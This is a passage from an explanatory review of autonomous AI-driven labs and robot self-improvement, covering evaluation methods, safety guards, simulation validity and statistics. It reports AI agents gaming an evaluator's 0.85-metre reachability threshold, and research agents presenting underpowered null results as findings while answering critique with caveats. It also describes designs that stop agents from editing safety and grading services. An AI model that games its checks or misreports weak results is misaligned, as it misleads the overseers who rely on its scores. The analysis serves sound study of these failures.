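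The journal published a correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original article. The corrected article reports that the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 target compounds. Another four results are inconclusive because known compounds could produce the same scans, and the A-Lab failed to make the remaining 17. The team says it refitted every scan by hand, checked whether known compounds could explain the peaks, and got a satisfactory fit in the 36 cases only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues also had a set of 36 compounds, but the match is a coincidence, because their set included the two made with human help and left out the seven impure ones.

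The correction narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. In the corrected article, "new" means new to the A-Lab's recipe-writing programs, and Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that other scientists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many targets. They also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, the A-Lab made most of its targets, often with a lot of by-product in the sample. But the corrected article gives no good reason to think that the A-Lab discovered 36 crystals, and the predictions it was supposed to confirm were of ordered crystals.

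Members of the same group have since built a program that evaluates several explanations for each scan. *Dara* (2025) compares the program's readings with those of human analysts and of Jade, another analysis program, on mixed starting powders and on reaction products. Mixed powders make a good test because whoever prepares them knows what they contain. The group now also has the system refer ambiguous scans to a human expert.

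Most reports on more recent laboratories still come from the laboratories themselves. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) describe GALILEO, their system for designing peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) as possible drugs. Robots make the peptides and measure their effects on cells, and people then check the results by hand with different kinds of test. Over five rounds, GALILEO condensed its results into a general design rule. To find out whether the rule holds more widely, another laboratory would have to test it on a drug target that was not used to derive it.

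### When the agent changes how the research is done

A change in how an agent chooses its experiments affects every recipe it looks for afterwards, while a better recipe affects only one product. For example, if a new set of ingredients turns into the same intermediate products as an earlier set that failed, the A-Lab doesn't heat the new set any further, on the assumption that the rest of the reaction will go the same way. This can reduce the number of recipes to try by up to 80%. But if the programs misidentify an intermediate product, the A-Lab will skip recipes that would have worked, and no failed experiment will reveal the mistake.

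To check whether the skipped recipes would have worked, the A-Lab can run a random sample of them. If it runs twenty and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the skipped recipes would have worked. That is fairly weak assurance for twenty experiments, and it applies only to the kinds of target the laboratory was working on at the time.

A fair comparison of two methods for choosing laboratory experiments requires running whole research campaigns with each method, and each campaign counts as one observation, however many samples it includes. The GPT-5 experiments with Ginkgo took six months, so running ten campaigns of that length with each method would occupy one such laboratory for ten years. Replaying old results is much faster, but it can show only what an agent would have learned from experiments that had already been run.

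The agent might also change the measure of success, for example by maximising working protein per dollar instead of protein per litre. This may be wise, because more searching can't recover a property the evaluator ignores, as Yang and colleagues point out. They also note that most AI systems optimise within a question, a set of variables and an evaluator that people supply. As with a changed grader in software, the laboratory has to measure samples from both the old and new protocols in both ways, which is possible only if it kept some of the old samples. It also has to check that the protein the new test counts as working does its job in practice.

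Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that had to make all these choices themselves. The experiments ran on computers because the subject was AI research. The agents received the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further computing credits. The original authors then reviewed what each agent wrote as if it were a conference submission.

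The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented that as a finding. With so little data, they would probably have missed a real effect. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

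These failures occurred despite repeated feedback. The agents had AI reviewers read their drafts in dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems when it worked on one of the questions in OpenAI's own agent software.

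Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. But anonymous peer review is also a flawed measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues add that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. This would be the same error as in the example of the fifty useless protocols, except that the results would be selected by reviewers' scores instead of yields.

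### Samples and releases that nobody can restore

A failed magnesium test uses up a few wells of reagent, but other experiments consume something irreplaceable, such as a tumour biopsy or a core of ancient ice. An agent's new procedure for extracting DNA could destroy the biopsy, so the laboratory can try it on surplus tissue first, then on part of the biopsy, with the rest kept frozen. The laboratory should also keep the raw data. Leeman and colleagues could question the A-Lab's conclusions because the A-Lab team had published its scans. Leftover powder would also let chemists run tests that a scan can't replace.

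A trial can also damage the equipment that later trials depend on. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a robot's grippers wear and its calibration drifts as it practises. In a laboratory, a spill from one bad recipe may contaminate a balance and alter every sample weighed on it afterwards. Running the old protocol alongside the new one as a control helps to detect such problems if the old protocol's yield suddenly changes too.

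Organisms released into the field are the hardest to check in advance, because they can reproduce and spread. In 1935, people released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and have since spread across much of northern Australia. If an AI agent redesigned a soil bacterium to feed crops, a greenhouse trial could measure how much the crops grew, but not where the bacterium would spread or which other microbes would acquire its genes.

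Scientists can limit the risk of releasing a bacterium by using an isolated site and starting with a strain that can't survive without a nutrient they supply. But this strain may behave differently from the one they eventually want to release, so its success is only partial evidence. A laboratory can adopt a promising result from an ordinary protocol and wait for others to replicate it. But scientists can't recall a bacterium after releasing it, so they have to repeat the experiment with fresh batches and in a second laboratory first.

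## How can a changed robot be tried when a failure may be irreversible?

Most robot trials take place indoors and release nothing that can spread, but they can still do lasting harm. If a new grip setting is too strong, the warehouse's robot arm may crush a parcel, strip the gears in its own gripper or break the fingers of someone reaching in. It may also spill a bottle or get stuck until someone frees it. Restoring the old setting repairs none of this. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives these risks, along with the effort of setting up each new attempt, as reasons why robots can't rely on trial and error as software agents do.

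Engineers therefore try to limit the damage a failed trial can do. They preserve a way to recover, and they put a trusted safety check between the new controller and the motors.

### What a reset costs

A reset returns the robot and its surroundings to a state where the next attempt can start. A software agent resets by opening a new sandbox, but in the warehouse somebody has to put the parcels back. If a grasp takes 10 seconds and the reset takes 50, the robot makes 60 attempts an hour instead of 360, and a person has to stand beside it all day.

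Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that the main problem is that data collection stops altogether, rather than just slowing down, while the robot waits for someone to come. Suppose the arm can put the parcels back by itself in 20 seconds, but one attempt in 50 leaves a parcel on the floor, out of reach. An unattended overnight run would then stop after about 25 minutes on average.

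### Exploring only where the robot can get back

Many methods for learning by trial and error assume that a robot can eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replace this assumption with a requirement. The robot starts from a home state s₀ and explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration plan is acceptable if there is a return plan π for which

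E[Pr(the robot gets from S_T to s₀ by following π)] ≥ δ,

where δ is a probability that people choose, such as 0.98. The expectation E averages over where the robot might be at the recall and over its uncertainty about how the world behaves.

A single return plan has to cover every possibility the robot can't yet tell apart. Suppose a robot can roll down a ramp into a basement with two exits. One leads back up and the other ends in a pit, but the robot doesn't know which. Although a way back exists, any plan the robot makes in advance has only a 50% chance of finding it, so the ramp is off limits at δ = 0.98. A list of forbidden places wouldn't be enough, because a step with a small risk of a fall may be acceptable once but almost certain to cause a fall if the robot keeps repeating it.

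Deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it also rules out some safe plans. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. A rover without the safety condition soon got stuck in one. With the condition set at δ = 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain in the same number of steps.

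The guarantee depends on how accurately the robot models its surroundings. The rover began with height maps from orbit and could measure nearby ground before driving onto it. A robot that models a wet floor as dry will calculate too high a probability of returning. The risk also adds up over many outings. If each of 100 independent outings has a 98% chance of a safe return, the chance that the robot returns safely from all of them is 13%.

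A robot that is able to return can also still cause damage, for example by knocking over a shelf. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) treats safety and the ability to return as separate conditions and finds that a rover needs both. In its simulation, a rover that explored without checking that it could return quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target.

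### Learning to undo the task

Moldovan and Abbeel's robot needs a model of its surroundings to calculate a way back. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, Leave No Trace, learns the way back from experience instead. It trains two policies, or rules that turn what the robot senses into its next movement. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting state.

Before each forward action, the software also estimates how well the reset policy would perform afterwards. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability that the reset succeeds. If it is below a threshold, the software cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. The estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so most of the experiments used 20 separately initialised networks and cancelled the action if even one gave a low value. A person steps in only after the reset policy has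 failed a set number of times.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the performance of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training, and it eventually performed better because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

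All these tests were simulations, in which the software can check exactly whether a reset has worked. A real robot has to judge that from noisy sensors. The method also assumes that the robot can get back from at least one state in which it has completed the task, which rules out cutting a cable or cracking an egg. More seriously, the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Eysenbach and colleagues also count all manual resets as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a puck out of reach. The method therefore suits tasks in which a mistake mostly wastes time, and it shouldn't be relied on to protect people from injury.

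### A trusted controller in reserve

When people can specify a danger in advance, engineers can add a guard that doesn't have to learn from accidents. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that its inventors proposed it partly for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. The new controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether it is nearing the edge of a safe region. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simple fallback controller that engineers trust. Nobody has to prove anything about the new controller, which is useful if an AI system has just rewritten it.

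The proof must instead cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the fallback, so the fallback can also be a neural network. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a machine with this kind of design can always revert to the last escape path that the software calculated and found safe.

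Designs differ on what happens after the fallback controller takes over. In the traditional design it keeps control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version retrains the new controller to behave more safely and returns control to it. This allows a trial to continue, but the machine still needs a safe fallback. A wheeled cart can brake, but freezing in mid-step is not a safe option for a walking robot, which may fall if it misses a foothold by a few centimetres.

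### A stopping distance that doubles

Suppose the warehouse also has a robot cart that carries crates at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the cart needs 4/8 = 0.5 metres. The guard applies full braking when the nearest obstacle is 0.5 metres away. A real guard would add a margin for its reaction time, since a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.2 metres.

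An agent then revises the loading plan so that the cart carries more crates per trip. The extra load halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², so the cart now needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The guard still triggers the brakes at 0.5 metres, so the cart reaches the obstacle at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.4 m/s. If the brakes exert the same force as before, the total mass must have doubled, and the cart hits with as much energy as the lighter one would have had without braking.

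A guard that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully will also throw crates on the floor. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method, which starts from a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe. For the cart, x consists of the distance D to the obstacle and the speed v, and a suitable function is h = D − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. In every state, the command u has to satisfy

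ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and for the cart, u is how hard it brakes. The command must come from U, the set of commands the machine can carry out. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, and engineers choose it to limit how fast the machine may use up its safety margin. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h can't fall any further.

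If engineers set α(h) to 2h per second, the inequality works out to u ≥ a(1 − 2h/v). At 2 m/s with the original load, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | None |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 4 m/s² |

The guard changes the new controller's command only when that command violates the inequality, and then by as little as possible. At 0.8 metres, it leaves a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged but raises a command to brake at 1 m/s² to 2.8 m/s².

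With the heavier load, the cart at 0.8 metres needs 1 metre to stop, so the true value of h is −0.2 and a collision is already unavoidable. The guard still uses the old deceleration, so it calculates h as +0.3 and commands 2.8 m/s² of braking, which the brakes can no longer deliver. The theorem is still correct, but it requires U to contain a suitable command for every state, and with the extra crates U no longer does.

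The method tolerates small errors. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside the safe region, the inequality makes the controller steer it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee holds for a larger region rather than the original one. If crossing the original boundary would mean hitting someone, engineers have to set the boundary further from the person.

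### Running a change and adopting it

The cart example involves two risks that are easy to confuse. The risk of running the candidate depends on what can go wrong during the trial, how many trips it includes and who is nearby. The risk of adopting the candidate without rechecking the guard's assumptions lasts as long as the change stays in force.

A successful trial may provide almost no evidence about the second risk. Suppose the cart's own controller usually stops it in time and the cart needs the guard once in 2,000 trips. A trial of 50 trips with the heavier load has a 97.5% chance of never needing the guard, so it will probably look perfect. If the warehouse then adopts the loading plan and the cart makes 200 trips a day, it will need the guard about once every ten days, and the guard will brake too late each time.

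Conversely, a clumsy controller that steers the robot toward the shelves every minute is fairly safe to run behind a correct guard, though nobody would want to adopt it.

Before adopting the loading plan, the warehouse should measure the loaded cart's stopping distance on an empty floor and update the guard. Alternatively, it could keep the 0.5-metre setting and limit the loaded cart to 1.4 m/s, at which it stops in that distance. Changes that don't involve the brakes can also require a recheck. A larger vision model may take longer to detect an obstacle, and a new route may cross a smoother floor. If engineers record the load, deceleration, delay and floor used to set each guard, they can see which changes affect it.

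Part of this recheck can run continuously. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends giving a learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case still hold. The cart could measure its deceleration at every ordinary stop and lower its speed limit when braking is weaker than expected. This would also catch tyre wear, which happens without any software change.

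### Agents that can't edit the guard

If agents can rewrite a robot's software, they might also rewrite the guard. ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the guard separate from that software. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and an AI coding agent. The agents try to raise the success rate on fiddly tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics processor in its socket and cutting a zip tie.

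In the first stage, agents write three services with human feedback. The safety service limits where and how the arms may move, and a breach ends the attempt as a failure. The verification service determines whether an attempt succeeded. For pins, it combines the camera view, the gripper's height and the measured force. The reset service returns the objects to the start of the hardest part of the task. The services are then fixed, so in the second stage the agents can call them but can't edit them. The agents can still rewrite the training code and the policies.

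The hardware also limits the gripper's force, so a misaligned pin makes it stall instead of pushing until something breaks. The limit matters because the stations run unattended and the agents execute commands without asking a person for permission.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99%, counting an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99% in eight tries. They aren't independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a miss is part of the skill. That is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but not when the robot crushes a parcel, because a retry can't undo the damage.

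In another task, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, all three coding agents succeeded in simulation when they wrote the control rules by hand. Two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied between trials. Using eight robots instead of one cut the search time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, though the agents' use of language models rose much faster than the number of robots.

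The human effort is harder to assess. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures for a task and specified how accurate and fast the verification had to be. Xiao and colleagues say this setup is needed only once, but they don't say how many hours it took, and they thank five people in the acknowledgements for operating the robots. "Without human intervention" therefore describes only the second stage of the project.

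Keeping the services fixed prevents an agent from raising its score by making the judge more lenient or widening the safety limits, but the limits can still become wrong. A region that is safe for an arm holding a pin may be too large for the same arm holding scissors, and a fixed service won't adjust it. The cart's guard failed in the same way, although nobody had edited it. Someone outside the loop has to be able to revise the services when the task or the hardware changes, and then repeat the earlier checks.

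### From simulation to full speed

Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, puts it down, and repeats this several times before going a little higher. Until they have more skill, the pilot keeps the helicopter low enough to land safely if they switch it off.

Engineers usually test a changed robot in much the same order. They start in simulation, where a crash does no damage but the physics is only approximate. They then restrain the real robot, for example by tethering a walking robot or putting blocks under a cart's wheels. Next, they let it move slowly with soft or worthless objects, behind a fence, while someone holds an emergency stop. Later they increase the speed and load and allow people nearby, preferably making one change at a time so that the cause of any new problem is obvious.

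One objection to this caution is that it removes the conditions in which failures occur. A tether holds up a robot that would otherwise have fallen. A stack of crates that is stable at walking pace may topple in a fast turn, and a nervous supervisor may press the stop button before anyone learns whether the robot would have recovered. Caution also limited exploration in experiments. In the grid world of Eysenbach and colleagues, the stricter rules for aborting stopped the robot from finding the goal when the threshold was high. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover learned nearly five times as much about Mars with δ = 0.70 as with 0.98. But the rover with no safety condition learned least of all, so the objection supports relaxing the limits step by step, not starting without them.

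Slow trials also reveal more if people measure how the robot behaves as well as whether it crashes. At 0.5 m/s, the cart stops in about 3 centimetres with its old load and 6 with the new one. Neither stop looks alarming, but the doubled distance shows that the deceleration has halved, and the formula then gives the metre needed to stop from 2 m/s. For the same reason, engineers should record every takeover by the guard and every press of the stop button as evidence against the candidate, even if the robot touched nothing.

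Testing at lower speeds works only for problems that change predictably with speed. It won't show whether the crates topple in a fast turn, so at some point the cart has to take that turn at full speed. Engineers can limit the damage by filling the crates with sand and clearing the floor, and they can push a foam dummy into the cart's path in place of a person. But they can't stage every combination of load, floor and passer-by that the cart will meet in a year.

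## How much can simulation and a few physical trials prove about a robot?

A simulator can run thousands of those combinations overnight without breaking anything. But its results apply to the real cart only if the simulated brakes, floor and crates behave enough like the real ones. Roboticists call the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and on hardware the simulation gap.

The gap is partly physical and partly visual. Simulators reproduce contact only approximately, as Zhou and colleagues note, and gripping a parcel depends almost entirely on contact. A policy that learned from real camera images may also misjudge a simulated parcel because the parcel casts no shadow on the next one. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the visual part separately in *PolaRiS* by letting real robots act while their policies saw simulated images, and found that the images caused most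 of the error in their setup.

### Does the simulator pick the better policy?

A simulator can get success rates wrong and still be useful if it ranks the controllers correctly. Suppose the warehouse's current grasp controller succeeds 60% of the time on the real robot and a revised one succeeds 75% of the time. A simulator that estimates 40% and 55% still leads to the right decision, while one that estimates 70% and 65% leads engineers to reject the better controller. Researchers therefore validate a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on hardware and comparing the results.

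*SimFoundry* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much real success rates differ between policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It takes the largest such difference for each policy, or zero if there is none, and averages these values across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the top two has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. One that reverses the whole order has an MMRV of (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.48.

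*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, an early set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER poorly predicts the real-world performance of newer general-purpose policies. It also uses photographs as backgrounds, so it can't test policies that use a moving camera on the robot's wrist, as most of these do.

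PolaRiS uses a three-dimensional copy of the room instead. Someone films the room for a few minutes, software turns the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that looks right from any angle, and a physics engine moves the robot and the objects. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time. In six environments that existed both in reality and in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst case. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, an older benchmark with hand-built scenes, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

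PolaRiS results should be treated with caution because the simulator tests a slightly altered copy of the policy that the robot will use. Before the test, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes so that it could cope with simulated images. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies.

Jain and colleagues also list only four policies. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, four pairs of scores would still have a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten. Strong correlations in all six environments are much harder to explain by chance, though the same policies appear in each.

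Newer evaluations give mixed results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the simulator picked the better of two policies in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. In the ninth, the policies' real success rates were 40% and 35%, so their order may have been due to chance. But their simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, so the simulator more than doubled the second policy's success rate, which is a more serious error than the swapped order suggests.

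*SceneRig* (2026) reports an MMRV (mean maximum rank violation, where lower is better) of 0.04 for its own scenes and 0.11 for SimFoundry's. Both figures cover ten policy-task pairs, so a simulator can score well partly by reproducing which tasks are hard. But someone choosing between two versions of a controller for one task needs the simulator to rank those versions correctly.

*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) reports no MMRV, because a simulator's ranking of policies can't be checked where real trials don't establish a ranking. It compared two policies on five tasks, and the real trials showed with confidence which policy was better on only two. The simulations agreed with the real order on one of those two tasks and disagreed on the other.

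### How many real trials does a comparison need?

Suppose the current grasp controller really succeeds 50% of the time and the revised one 70%. After ten attempts with each, there is a 12% chance that the current one will have succeeded more often and a 12% chance of a tie.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates p and q, with a 5% error rate, each controller needs about

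n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

trials. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the error rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table assumes 60 attempts an hour, the rate at which the warehouse's arm can work if a person puts the parcels back.

| True success rates | Trials per controller | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | Half an hour |
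| 50% and 70% | 90 | 3 hours |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 13 hours |
| 12% and 16% | 1,180 | 39 hours |

The last row comes from a simulated test in *SceneSmith* (2026). A standard policy succeeded in 16% of 100 scenes and a deliberately degraded one in 12%, which the paper presents as evidence that its automatic evaluation can detect meaningful differences. The automatic judge was accurate, agreeing with people on 99.7% of 300 judgments, but 100 scenes are too few to support that claim. Both policies ran in the same scenes, which makes the comparison more precise. But even if the results differed in only four scenes and the standard policy won all four, it would do so by chance one time in 16 if the two policies were equally good.

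Experimenters can run fewer trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) is about near-optimal stopping in such comparisons. For example, with the betting test used for repeated acceptance decisions, experimenters could run both controllers from the same starting positions and bet 40% of their stake on the revised one whenever the results differ. They accept the change when the stake reaches 40 and give up when it falls to 0.2. If the true success rates are 50% for the original controller and 70% for the revised one, this takes about 65 pairs on average instead of 90, with about the same chance of accepting the change. If both controllers succeed half the time, the experimenters give up after about 40 pairs on average. A single comparison can still take well over 90 pairs.

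Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, experimenters can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 30 grasps without a drop, they can be 95% confident only that the robot drops fewer than one parcel in ten. To be as confident that it drops fewer than one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 grasps without a drop, which would take 500 hours at one grasp a minute.

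### When a robot practises in a learned simulator

Some simulators replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will record after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to repeat RoboArena's tests of eight policies in 100 hours of computing on a single high-end processor. GPT-4o judged the simulated attempts, and the resulting ranking of the policies closely matched the real one. Jain and colleagues had worse results with an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, which had an MMRV of 0.22 and often predicted impossible events when the gripper touched something.

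In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to the training data. People who demonstrate a task mostly succeed, so a world model trained on demonstrations sees few failures and tends to predict success. Yin and colleagues instead let a robot arm play with objects, for up to eight hours at a time without supervision, and trained their model on 30 hours of recordings that included slips, collisions and missed grasps. They then ran 18 policies 20 times each on the real robot and 50 times each in the model. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.88. Some of the remaining scatter is due to chance, because a success rate from 20 trials has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

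This correlation comes from policies that hadn't trained inside the model. A policy that practises in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Yin and colleagues let policies practise in the PlayWorld model and in a comparison model trained on demonstrations. Practice in PlayWorld improved real success rates by up to 65%. Practice in the comparison model helped less and became unstable. Real success fell there as policies learned movements that worked only in the model's false predictions.

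The PlayWorld model also makes some false predictions, and a policy that practises in it for longer might eventually exploit those too. An agent that keeps optimising a robot in simulation therefore needs to keep running new physical trials, because a correlation between simulated and physical results measured at the start may not hold for later policies.

### 123 rounds and an empty shelf

Improvements can also fail to accumulate when the whole experiment takes place in simulation and nothing has to transfer to a physical robot. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had AI agents improve a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task, which took about fifteen steps, was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge and clear anything already there.

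Three agents did the work, running first on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. The first wrote a program for each task. The second studied records of the failures, including pictures from the robot's cameras, and proposed code changes to skills such as finding a shelf or grasping a jar. The third found and installed outside models when the second decided that code alone couldn't fix a failure. People could not write skills, but they could repair the test apparatus, which included the evaluators, the acceptance tests, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's motors.

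A changed skill first had to fix the recorded failure that prompted the change. The old and new versions then ran in new scenes and on a task that the proposing agent never saw. Wang later added tests on recorded failures hidden from the agents, and tests of other skills that the change might affect.

The agents attempted 847 changes, and the tests accepted 57. Yet the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts and a cabinet task in all 256. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at a simpler task, moving an object to the sink. An earlier step had failed in nine of those successes, and Wang describes most of the 14 as accidents in which the robot let go of the object elsewhere and it fell into the sink.

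The 486 failures without a success are weaker evidence than the same result from 486 independent trials of one software version, which would put the success rate below about 0.6%. The simulator was deterministic and reused the same four scenes for each task. Results for the fridge and cabinet tasks didn't change at all from round 90 to round 102, so many of these attempts added no information. The attempts also cover more than a hundred versions of the robot's software.

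Wang argues that an accepted change improves the whole task only if the agent has a correct description of the failure and can make the change that would fix it, and the test can detect the improvement.

The agents did well when all three held. The condiments were out of the robot's view at the start, and the evaluator at first reported only that the robot had picked the wrong object, so the agents tried to improve how it chose among the objects it could see. After Wang corrected the evaluator to report that the target wasn't visible, the agents asked for a model that chooses where to look, found a bug in it and built a working search skill. By round 16, the robot looked around when it couldn't see its target.

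The apparatus often misreported other failures. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the robot arm's base. The robot learned to stop at almost exactly that distance, between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away in 276 recorded cases. The evaluator marked these as successes, but the grasps that followed couldn't reach the objects. Luo and colleagues warn that scoring errors can reinforce faulty actions, which a physical robot would then carry out on real objects.

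The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one, and the agents had no good way to fix this. The proposing agent could only write code, so it added geometric rules until the skill had 3,056 lines and 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts, these rules always fixed one of two recorded failures but never the other. A model that interprets images and text together correctly identified the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents installed such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's skills never called them.

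The tests were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. One rule required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures of a given kind. There were usually only one or two such failures, so a change that fixed one of two was rejected. Between rounds 40 and 65, the tests also accepted 22 changes that had produced neither a win nor a loss in the new scenes, so the only evidence for them came from failures the agent had already seen.

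People made 113 repairs to the test apparatus, about two for every accepted change. Wang says all three conditions hold almost automatically in software, where a failing test shows what went wrong. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified suggest that this claim is too strong, but software teams don't usually have to find physical errors such as a description of a motor's speed that is wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

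### Why an improved skill may not improve the task

Wang's formula for a chain of steps shows why later skills are so hard to improve. Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds after all the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability that all m steps succeed is

S = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ.

If a change raises pⱼ by Δpⱼ and affects nothing else, the task's success rate rises by

ΔS = (p₁ × ... × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × ... × pₘ).

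The first bracket is the chance of reaching the improved step, and the last is the chance of finishing the task after that step. With fifteen steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 21% of the time. Making one step perfect raises this only to 23%.

Researchers also learn less about steps that a robot rarely reaches. In rounds 66 to 123, 57% of attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and only 0.9% got past the fifth. At that rate, 90 trials of the sixth step would take about 10,000 attempts at the whole task. Most of the evidence, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes, therefore concerned the first step, finding things. In round 118, the agents improved the grasp, and the gain appeared again when Wang's tests repeated the comparison in new scenes. Still, none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded.

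Wang suggests starting some tests partway through the task, just before the step that changed. This is easy in a simulator, while on a real robot somebody has to arrange the objects each time. These tests measure whether a skill has improved, but the robot still has to complete the whole task from the beginning.

These findings all come from one run in one simulator, with one kitchen layout and no control group. Wang changed the agents' models and repaired the tests during the run, so the results can't show how much each problem mattered or whether a different agent would have succeeded.

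### Recursia's selection and regression gates

Recursia, another system for improving robot skills, made more progress when its tests required changes to help the robot complete more tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its checks. A selection gate rejects a change that doesn't help the robot complete enough additional tasks, and a regression gate rejects one that makes the robot fail too many tasks it used to complete.

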